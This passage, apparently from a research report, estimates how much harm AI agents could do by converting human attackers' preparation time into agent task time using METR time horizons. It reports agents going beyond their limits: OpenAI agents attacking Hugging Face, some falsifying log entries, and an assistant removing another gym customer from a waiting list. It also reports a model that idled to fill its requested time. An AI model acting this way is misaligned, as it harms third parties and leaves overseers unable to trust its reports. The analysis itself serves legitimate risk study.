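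If OpenAI is coded as the actor, the Hugging Face incident was an accident, because the company made no attempt by the definition used here. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated and did not ask them to attack anyone. An insurer that wants to know how often AI companies damage others would still count the incident.

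The early reports would have misled a coder about the number of agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the campaign to "an autonomous agent framework", and the detailed timeline that Schneier quotes refers to "the agent" throughout. In late August, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that there had been about 700 attackers instead of one or two. A researcher working in July would probably have entered one agent and 41 servers, which would have greatly overstated what a single run could do. Coders should record the number of instances as "unknown" until someone has examined the logs.

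### How long the attack lasted

Published accounts disagree about the duration because they start and stop the clock at different events.

| Duration | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 hours | first code run on a Hugging Face server | administrator control of several groups of servers |
| About 21 hours | first data taken from production servers, 04:40 on 11 July | a large share of the agents stopped, 01:30 on 12 July |
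| About 2½ days | entry into Hugging Face's production systems, 11 July | Hugging Face cut off access, 13 July |
| About 4½ days | first recovered action, 02:28 on 9 July | last recovered action, 14:14 on 13 July |
| Six days | 7 July | 13 July |
| 72 days | first attempt to break into OpenAI's own systems, 8 May | OpenAI noticed, 19 July |

The shortest figure comes from an OpenAI conference talk, which Willison (2026) summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The 21-hour figure comes from METR's timestamps. Hugging Face first wrote of "a weekend", which fits because 11 July was a Saturday. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the company later corrected its wording to separate the two and a half days inside its own systems from the four and a half days of the whole recovered campaign.

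The Washington Examiner's "six-day period" appears to be the length of the investigation window, not the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and its partner Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July. The 72 days include earlier agents with other tasks, most of which were unrelated to Hugging Face.

Activity was also uneven within these periods. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 1,135 recovered actions for 10 July and 7,677 for 11 July, out of 17,613 in all. That averages about 25 for each of the 700 attackers, but the count comes mainly from the logs of one outside server they used. It greatly understates their effort, since the full record of a single agent's run was often millions of words or word fragments long.

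Preparation time is separate from the durations in the table. For the coordinated set, preparation began on 8 July, when agents first tried to obtain material from Hugging Face, and lasted between two and three days. The agent that first got data out had taken up the search for a way in only about 19 hours earlier. Measuring from 8 May would give 64 days and put the case over a 30-day limit. It seems better to count May and June toward the agents' skill, as Kerviel's years in the bank's support staff counted toward his. OpenAI trained the research model during those months, when agents were already using an earlier message board.

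### A gym member and a hacker

In August 2026, an Australian man whom reporters call Andrew asked his AI assistant to book gym classes for him. The assistant got around the gym's restrictions and reserved classes months ahead, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. It moved him from fourth to third by removing another customer, and could not put that customer back. 钟 (2026), in *让AI帮忙预约健身课，它却黑掉了整个系统*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that the whole episode took a few minutes.

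The actor here is the assistant. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals and cyber security agency, noted that the user did not explicitly approve the removal. His request makes this less clear-cut, since nobody can move up a queue without someone else losing a place, but there are legitimate ways to move up. The resource level is one assistant with one customer's gym account. If the assistant handled the two requests in separate runs, with saved notes between them, the unit is a chain, though this would hardly change the record. The IT168 article lists the user, the maker of the agent software, the model provider and the gym's booking system as candidates for legal responsibility, but none of them has to be the actor in a dataset.

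Andrew's account may be unreliable. He works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports considerable public scepticism about his story.

In October, a human was clearly the actor. Satter's *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies within a couple of weeks, leaving almost all the work to AI agents. The researchers estimated the cost at about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). InternetUA's *ШІ самостійно зламав понад 100 сайтів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters story, adds that the hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, that the agents attacked more than 1,200 sites, and that a break-in typically took them about 23 hours.

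The hacker wanted the break-ins, so this case counts as a single human actor with about $5,000 and very capable equipment. One plan covered all the sites, so the case gets one row, with more than 100 sites as the outcome. A researcher could instead give each site its own row and find that about 8% of the attacks succeeded. That figure is useful to someone who runs a website, but it is a poor measure of what one person can do.

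The number of agents in such a case affects the effort hours but not the count of actors. If the agents spent 23 hours on each of 1,200 sites, they worked for about 27,600 hours, equivalent to 82 agents running continuously for two weeks. If the 23 hours apply only to the 100 successful break-ins, the total is 2,300 hours, or about seven agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a campaign with 44 agents, which had one actor if one person directed them all.

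The October record is unusual because it includes failures. Snorre Fagerland, a security researcher, found about two dozen unprotected installations of the software and could watch attackers use it. But a collection built this way would include only people careless enough to leave their systems open, and more skilled operators might do better.

### Whether AI incidents can form their own class

There are still few cases in which an agent, and not its operator, chose the harm. RMIT's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* counts three organisations that Anthropic's models entered during tests and four that OpenAI's agents entered. Information Age adds one company that a Meta model hacked. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) mentions an agent that invented identities to trick people into installing malicious code. Adding the gym and an Australian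 public health website that an OpenAI agent got into brings the total to at most eleven, or ten if the health website is one of OpenAI's four.

None of these incidents is known to have come near 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. With ten independent cases and no such outcome, the 95% upper limit on the probability is about 26%, which is far too high to be informative. Ten cases are also far too few to fit the tail of the distribution. The incidents are not all comparable, since several happened in tests, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

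Companies also decide which incidents to disclose, and when. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) appeared on 24 September, but the break-in happened earlier in the summer. As with human cases, hidden successes and abandoned attempts are also missing from the record.

AI cases could be much better documented than human ones. A developer can log when a run started, what it did and what it cost, and can count the runs in which nothing happened, which would supply the denominator that human cases lack. But even the best-documented incident, the Hugging Face attack, has gaps. OpenAI withheld the agents' budgets, so the resource level is unknown. Most of the records METR examined were missing a little activity, and in about 7% of them the agents had falsified some entries, apparently only as small tests. METR used about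 $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days of analysis, and few incidents will get that much attention.

Public databases record much less. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), the entry for the gym case, consists mainly of an AI-generated summary and labels for the industry and type of harm. It has no fields for duration, cost or number of agents. Researchers who want to use these incidents later should start a separate list now, with columns for the number of agent instances, any memory they shared, each run's budget, and whether a person wanted the harm. For now, such a list can show which human cases have AI counterparts, but it can't be used to estimate a probability.

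## Converting human preparation time into task time for an AI agent

The human cases give preparation time in days, but an AI agent and a person don't do the same amount of work in a day. Someone with a job may spend two hours a day on a plan, while an agent can work around the clock. An agent may also fail at work that a patient person would eventually get right. To use a human case to estimate what an agent could do in 30 days, a researcher has to work out how much skilled work the case involved, how likely an agent would be to complete it, and how long the agent would take.

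The table shows the conversion for one invented case, which took 95 days to prepare. More than half of the single-actor plots in the American Terrorism Study took that long or less. Each range covers only the error at that step and assumes the values above it are correct.

| Step | Value in the example | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | 95 days | 80 to 110 days |
| Effort hours, at 2 hours a day | 190 hours | 95 to 380 hours |
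| Computer work, at 30% of effort hours | 57 hours | 38 to 86 hours |
| Human-equivalent task time | 20 hours | 11 to 35 hours |
| Agent's 50% time horizon | 16 hours | 7 to 37 hours |
| Chance that the agent completes the work | 42% | 14% to 69% |
| Agent's running time | 4 hours | 2 to 20 hours |
| Clock time with fixed delays | 16 days | 10 to 17 days |
| Cost of running the agent | $210 | under $1 to $210 |

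### From calendar days to hours of skilled work

The estimate of two hours a day is the least certain number in the first half of the table. A court file may show when someone bought equipment, but it almost never shows how long they worked. A researcher can count the days with a recorded act of preparation and estimate the hours for each, but this gives only a lower limit because much work leaves no trace. Anything from one to four hours a day is plausible, and that range matters far more than a vague start date.

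Task time excludes most waiting, such as waiting for a parcel to arrive, since the person isn't working on the task then. The length of each wait should go into a separate column, because an agent would have to wait too.

Next, the researcher subtracts the hours the person spent on hesitation and physical work. Time spent deciding whether to go through with the act didn't contribute to it. Physical work needs more care, because the harm may have depended on it. If it did, and the agent has no way to get the work done, the case has no counterpart for that agent and the conversion stops. If the work was incidental, or was an ordinary service that anyone could pay for, the researcher subtracts its hours from the agent's total but keeps the days it took among the fixed delays.

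In the example, hesitation and physical work took 133 of the 190 hours and left 57 hours of computer work. Two coders with the same documents could easily put the share of computer work at 20% or 45% instead of 30%, which would give 38 or 86 hours.

Suppose the person spent 25 of those 57 hours learning a general skill, such as a programming language. A language model already has most of this knowledge from training, so we subtract these hours too. We keep the hours spent learning about a particular organisation, because the agent would have to learn the same things.

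The remaining 32 hours overstate how demanding the work was because a novice spent them. A beginner might spend six hours on an error that a specialist would recognise in ten minutes. In the example, a specialist would need 20 hours for the same work.

For insiders, the actual preparation time is too short rather than too long. Rita Crundwell, who stole from the city of Dixon for 21 years, probably needed very little time to set up her fraud because she had run the city's bookkeeping for so long. A competent accountant with the same access but no knowledge of Dixon would have needed longer, and that accountant's time is the one to record. The best way to estimate it is to give a general description of the work to several specialists who don't know how the case ended, ask each how long it would take, and use the geometric mean of their answers. An error of 1.75 times in either direction seems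 realistic, so an estimate of 20 hours would have a range of 11 to 35 hours.

### What a time horizon measures

Human-equivalent task time is useful because researchers measure AI agents in the same unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it would take a person who knows the field but is new to that task.

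Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out how METR obtained its figures up to May 2026. The suite has 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores every answer. METR times professional software engineers, typically over about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. Each model then attempts the same tasks several times without help, and METR fits the curve

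ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, a reflects the model's ability, and b determines how quickly p falls as t increases. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

A model with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The model itself might spend 40 minutes or two days on such a task, but the calculation doesn't use its running time.

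The horizon also doesn't measure how long someone can safely leave an agent alone. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose first job was to ask a colleague where some code was stored. It sent the question to the wrong person, a mistake that someone glancing at the screen could have corrected at once. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

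### The newest estimates

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR had few very long tasks, and it had more often guessed than timed how long people needed for them. Human attempts in the original study ended after eight hours (*review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*), so nobody could have timed a longer task in full.

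That spring, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and the example uses that figure. There were again few tasks of that length, so the estimate is more reliable as a lower limit than as a measurement.

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2023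 at 129 days. At these rates the horizon grows seven to ten times in a year, so an estimate is of little use unless it names the model and the date.

Errors in the human times also affect every horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 16-hour horizon anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and did not finish, and accounting for these failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

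Part of this error may cancel in the conversion. If METR's engineers were unusually fast, the horizons are too short, but a task time based on similar specialists would also be too short. The chance of success depends on the ratio of the task time to the horizon, so the specialists' speed matters less than their similarity to METR's engineers.

A larger problem is that METR's main suite consists of software tasks whose answers a program can check. METR's November tests also included work that requires judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met Epoch's standard for employees.

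Figures from inside AI companies are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the estimates.

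*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at a success rate of 80%. Horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those Naam calculated from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. He inferred the METR-scale figures from another index of AI capability, so the exact ratios deserve little confidence. Researchers may also hand agents vague or even impossible tasks, which METR would have removed from its suite. But the work in a human case was usually vague too, and nobody checked beforehand that it could be done.

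### Two curves for the chance of success

A horizon gives the chance of success at only one task length. To get the chance at 20 hours, the researcher has to assume a curve. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed the simplest one, in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of human-equivalent work. Success then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and the half-life is the 50% horizon h:

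P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

If h is 16 hours, the agent has a 42% chance of completing a 20-hour task and an 8% chance of completing a 57-hour one. Failing to convert novice's hours to specialist's hours would therefore cut the agent's estimated chance of success to about a fifth. Using all 190 effort hours as the task length would give a chance of about one in 3,800. If h is a 40-hour work week, as the November reports suggest for GPT-6 Astra, the chance rises to 71% at 20 hours and 37% at 57.

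METR's curve also passes through 50% at the horizon, but its shape elsewhere depends on b. The table compares the two curves for a 16-hour horizon, using one steep and one gentle slope for illustration. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 63% when b is 1 and by 39% when b is 0.5.

| Human-equivalent task time | Half-life model | METR's curve, b = 1 | METR's curve, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
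| 1 hour | 96% | 98% | 88% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 42% | 42% | 46% |
| 57 hours | 8% | 14% | 29% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 16% |

The choice of curve hardly affects the answer for tasks near the horizon but largely determines it for much longer tasks. Far beyond the horizon, METR's curve falls like a power law, while Ord's falls exponentially. The disagreement resembles the one over the tail of the harm distribution, and in both cases the data are scarcest where the curves differ most.

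OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. In October, the success rate was 46% on tasks of two to four hours, so it should have been about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI reported 35%. In March, the rate on the shorter tasks was 23%, which predicts 5% on the longer ones, but the reported rate was 13%. METR's curve can fit both pairs, with a b of about 0.5 in October and 0.7 in March. However, researchers choose what to delegate, and they may hand over a long task only when it looks easy.

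The half-life model also implies that an AI agent's 80% horizon is always about a third of its 50% horizon. Readers of the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two horizons had grown together for years, until the 50% horizon began to grow faster in the newest models. Some METR staff suspected noise in the recent estimates, so this change is weak evidence against a fixed ratio.

Wang and colleagues found that in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, half of the original faults came in the first 18% of the run. If the risk were constant, faults would cluster that early only on tasks so hard that the agents had about a 2% chance of completing them. The risk seems more likely to be highest near the start, when an agent interprets the task and makes a plan. An agent that gets through the first few hours may then be more likely to complete the rest than Ord's model predicts. But failed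 runs often continue long after the mistake, which makes the fault look earlier than it would in a run of normal length. Wang and colleagues also relied on an AI model to do the annotation.

Tasks that take a person 20 hours vary a great deal in how hard they are for an AI, and success falls more slowly across a mix of easy and hard tasks than it would for any one of them. Ord's half-life model might therefore hold for each task even though METR's curve fits the average. A researcher who knows only that a task would take a specialist 20 hours is in effect drawing a random task of that length, so METR's curve seems the better choice for the main estimate. For tasks well beyond the horizon, the half-life model gives a useful low estimate to report beside it.

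Both curves use only task length, which is an uneven guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as those that take 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with length, which is reassuring for a 20-hour task, but the longest tasks are again the scarcest in the data.

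### Work across several programs

Much of the computer work in human cases consists of filling in forms, reading and answering messages, and moving information between programs, rather than software engineering. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 jobs of this kind, including an expense claim that requires using a tutorial, an old web portal, receipts, emails and a bank account. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

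The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs within 500 steps. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld benchmark, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. If the two sets of tasks differed only in length, METR's curve through these points would have a 50% horizon of roughly 17 minutes and a b of about 0.5. But the new jobs also involve more programs and sometimes change while the agent is working, so these estimates only indicate scale. AI companies have released stronger models since.

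The agents' completion rate fell almost to zero on the longest jobs. They could operate the programs well, but they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

Their average partial score was much higher, at 54.8%. The figure to use for a human case depends on how the harm came about. The full-completion rate of 20.6% is the right measure if a single mistake would have prevented the harm. It would be too low if each finished part did some damage, because an agent that completed half of the work could still have done harm.

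In the worked example, a horizon measured on software tasks makes sense only if the 20 hours are mostly software work. If 15 hours are programming and five are correspondence and paperwork, the researcher should estimate the agent's chance of success on each part separately and multiply the two. The agent may well fail at the correspondence and paperwork, even though they take less time.

### Clock time and fixed delays

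The running time is the human-equivalent task time divided by the agent's speed relative to a person's. There is no standard figure for this speed because it isn't part of METR's method. The example assumes that the agent works five times as fast as a person, so a 20-hour task takes four hours. At ten times human speed, it would take two.

Speed doesn't shorten a delivery, a bank's processing time, another person's reply or a journey. Suppose the act in the example depended on a delivery that took ten days and on two replies that took three days each, one after the other. If nothing can overlap,

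clock time = fixed delays + running time

and the agent needs 16 days and four hours. Hours of work have fallen from 190 to four, a factor of almost 48, but calendar time has fallen only from 95 days to 16, a factor of six. Even an infinitely fast agent could not do better than that.

An agent may still save some waiting time by scheduling steps better. If the delivery doesn't depend on the replies, both waits can start on the first day, and the total drops to about ten days. If any of ten people could give the needed answer, an agent can write to all ten at once. When replies arrive at random after an average of three days, the first of ten arrives after about seven hours on average. A person could also write to all ten, but it would take them more effort. Before removing a delay, the researcher should check whether the act required an answer from one particular person.

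Fixed delays also affect which human cases belong in the class. With a 30-day limit, the 95-day case is excluded if the researcher compares human days directly with agent days, but it qualifies after conversion, because an agent would need only 16 days. A case in which the person waited 40 days for a permit would be excluded however little work it involved. Long waits may also outlast the agent's run. If a new run has to take over from saved notes, the researcher is dealing with a chain of instances rather than a single one.

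An agent given a time limit of 30 days may not work for 30 days. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on tasks for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and measured how long the agents ran.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error factor | Increase in running time when the request is 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |
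| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. When asked to work for the longest period set for each task, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of the period. It kept closer to the requested time on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. GPT-6 Astra ran close to the requested time, but in 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed, it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

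A researcher who assumes that an agent will fill a month with useful work may therefore overstate what one instance does with its budget. Stopping early is a behavior of present models and the software around them, though, and an operator can tell an agent that stopped early to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in the same software, so the gap between them suggests that a developer can change this behavior from one model to the next.

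### What the run would cost

The Rundown AI reports two figures from OpenAI that give a rough hourly price for running agents. In October, median agent use was $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the daily cost by the daily running time gives about $53 an hour, or $210 for the four hours in the example. The true hourly cost could be somewhat different because this calculation divides a median by an average.

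Other agents are far cheaper. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies' websites in October spent about $5,000 on between 2,300 and 27,600 hours of agents' work, or between $0.18 and $2.17 an hour. At the lowest price, four hours would cost less than a dollar. The cheaper agents may use weaker models with shorter horizons, so a researcher shouldn't combine the price of one system with the horizon of another.

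A failed run raises the cost if the agent has to start again. With a 42% chance of success per try, it would need an average of 2.4 tries, which would cost about $500 at OpenAI's prices. If the tries are independent, three would give it an 81% chance of at least one success. However, Nguyen and Fithian's best model allows runs of the same AI on the same task to be correlated. In the extreme case, an AI with a 50% success rate always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest, so trying again makes no difference. A failure may also alert someone, which would rule out a second try.

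### How the errors combine

The errors in effort hours, the share of computer work, the specialist's time and the horizon can each be written as a factor in either direction: 2, 1.5, 1.75 and 2.3. If all the errors in the human case went the same way, the 20 hours could be anything from 4 to 105. That is unlikely if the errors are independent. For independent errors, the researcher takes the logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds the squares and takes the square root:

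√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.75)²) ≈ 0.98

This corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, so the human-equivalent task time is between 7.5 and 53 hours. With the horizon's error included, the ratio of task time to horizon is uncertain by a factor of 3.6. Under the half-life model, the chance of success is then between 4% and 79%.

The horizon contributes most to this range, followed by the number of hours a day. Even with perfect knowledge of the human case, the range would be 14% to 69%. Measuring the agent better improves the conversion of every case, while more archival work on one case soon stops helping.

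The 4% to 79% range still assumes that METR's software tasks represent the work fairly. If the work is closer to OpenAI's delegated research, extending the October figures along METR's curve gives a chance of about 19% at 20 hours, while extending them with a constant risk gives well under 1%. These belong in the results as separate estimates, because estimating the hours more carefully won't show which kind of task the work resembles.

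All the success rates, unlike the 20 hours, will also be out of date within months. The dataset should therefore store the human-equivalent task time, its range and the fixed delays, and leave the chance of success to a separate calculation that anyone can repeat for a newer model.

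## Judging whether the human record applies to AI agents

An agent with the same amount of time as a person won't necessarily do the same amount of harm, even after the conversion to task time, because people and agents differ in other ways. For an estimate to carry over, harm must have the same distribution for a person and an agent with the same preparation time, resources and other relevant traits:

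P(H ≥ h | A, T, R, X, person) = P(H ≥ h | A, T, R, X, agent)

X stands for every trait that affects harm but doesn't appear in T or R, such as fear of prison. The record must also contain people who share the agent's traits, a requirement statisticians call overlap. Without them, a researcher has no data to calculate the left side of the equation.

Suppose 1,000 people made attempts. Of the 900 without specialist skills, 1% reached the threshold h, and of the 100 with such skills, 20% did. The overall rate is 2.9%, but the right estimate for an agent with specialist skills is 20%, based on just those 100 people. If the record had contained only the other 900, the estimate would have been 1%, and nothing in the data would have shown that it was far too low.

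### Seven traits

An AI agent has no body, so it can't commit most of the violence in the record unless it can pay or trick people into acting for it. Fraud, trading losses and computer attacks don't require a body, so a researcher can restrict the reference class to them, but the lists contain the fewest failures for these kinds of harm.

An agent has much broader knowledge than any one person. Someone may know how to falsify accounts but not how to move the money abroad, while an agent has some knowledge of both. Few people in the record had so many kinds of expertise. But agents fail at things that most people find easy, such as keeping track of earlier instructions. Matching an agent with a human expert will probably overstate some of its abilities and understate others.

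Task time accounts for how quickly an agent finishes, but not for how little time that leaves defenders. A security team that takes a day to respond to an alarm might stop a person who needs a week, but not an agent that needs five hours. Speed may therefore raise the chance of success as well as shorten the preparation, but human cases provide little evidence of how much the chance rises.

An AI agent's ability to copy itself matters to an estimate whenever many copies are running, because they share faults, but not when the estimate is about one isolated run.

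Fear of punishment sometimes limits harm after an attack has worked. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) describe Conficker, a criminal group's worm that reached about ten million machines from 2008. The group never used the worm for a major attack, because it had drawn so much attention. An AI agent with no fear of prison might have gone ahead, although it might also have held back to avoid being shut down.

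The record includes people who didn't fear punishment, such as attackers who expected to die. But most of them were violent, while an agent's closest counterparts are fraudsters and hackers. For the record to apply to agents, it must include people with the same combination of traits, and it probably contains very few who could do great harm using only a computer and didn't fear punishment.

AI agents also differ from human attackers in their motives. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. The people behind about a quarter of them clearly wanted money, and those behind about an eighth wanted to show off their skill. In most AI incidents so far, the agent did harm while trying to finish a task someone had given it. Such incidents are probably more common than deliberate attacks, because they don't require any wish to hurt people, and probably less severe, because the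 agent has no reason to look for the most damaging target.

### Arguments for and against using the record

An agent that tries to steal from a bank faces the same account balances, payment limits and fraud department as a human thief. Deliveries and journeys take just as long. These constraints largely determine how much damage a successful act does, whoever carries it out. The early incidents fit this view. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means.

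The main argument against applying the human record to AI agents builds on Amodei's point that people seldom have both the skill and the wish to do great harm. The average human attempt would then be a poor guide to an actor with both.

People also designed today's defences to stop other people, and have adapted those defences as attackers changed. ILOVEYOU, a worm that took about two weeks of one person's work, infected some 50 million computers in 2000. Microsoft introduced regular security updates in 2003 because of such worms, and email filters improved at about the same time. By 2018, the average effort behind a piece of malicious software had risen from about one month of one person's work to ten months, according to research that Halstead and Righetti cite. Two weeks of preparation could do far more harm in 2000 than later, so X should include the date of a case along with the actor's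 traits.

AI may change the defences again. Halstead and Righetti expect the release of models that are better at finding software flaws to increase the risk from worms for between two weeks and three months, while users are still installing updates. They consider the longer-term effect ambiguous, because software makers can use the same models to remove flaws before releasing their software.

The human record seems a reasonable guide to how much damage follows once someone has broken into a company's network or taken over an account, but it is a much poorer guide to how often agents will try or succeed.

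### The worst human case

An agent could do more harm than the worst human case. The two most damaging worms on Halstead and Righetti's list are WannaCry and NotPetya, which North Korea and Russia, respectively, released in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate the losses at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. WannaCry had an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion with modest changes. States are not single actors, but luck also affects how much harm individuals do. Kerviel's bank would have lost nothing if it had discovered his trades three weeks earlier.

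Also, not every capable agent could match the worst human case. Kerviel had a bank's credit behind him and Shipman had his patients' trust for more than two decades, while an assistant with access to one customer's gym account has neither.

Even an agent that resembled human actors in every relevant way would be unlikely to equal the record. If agents' attempts came from the same distribution as people's, the largest case would be equally likely to be any one of them. After n human attempts, the chance that one agent attempt sets a new record would be 1/(n + 1), or one in 1,000 after 999 human attempts. For m agent attempts, the chance that at least one of them sets a record would be

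m / (m + n)

so 999 agent attempts would have an even chance of producing a new worst case, although no single attempt was more dangerous than a human one.

### Attempts, success and severity

The number of attempts, the chance of success and the severity of the harm can change separately. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes an account published on 24 November 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They worked faster than people without such tools, searched more thoroughly and spent little. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Ordinary good practice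 would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. Both are familiar results of computer attacks. Attacks seem to require fewer resources and to have become more frequent without becoming more severe, as the agency had predicted. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

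However, the number of incident reports depends not only on how many attacks are attempted, but also on how many at least partly succeed and how many of those the victims notice. The NCSC describes AI-assisted attacks as noisy, so victims may notice a larger share of them than of attacks by people. Reports can also arrive late. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in attacks to September.

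The success rate can also change while the number of attempts stays the same. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a test on a simulated network that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, and the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 successful runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 notes that the model's safeguards were switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company would be harder to break into, so a 100% success rate should not go into the dataset. But the jump suggests that success rates from the autumn may soon be out of date. The NCSC called the progress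 "a major step change" in the title of a post published the same day as AISI's results.

More attempts can lower the target probability while total harm rises. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 50 of them (5%) reach h. Cheap tools then bring in 9,000 more attempts by less careful people, and 1% of these attempts reach h. The number of harmful attacks rises from 50 to 140, while the chance per attempt falls from 5% to 1.4%. Reporting only the chance per attempt would suggest that the danger had fallen.

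### From one run to millions

The target probability is a chance per attempt, and nearly all runs of an AI agent include no attempt. If one run in 100,000 includes an attempt, and one attempt in 100 reaches h, the chance per run is one in ten million. This is negligible for a single run, but if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one in ten million reaches h is about 63%.

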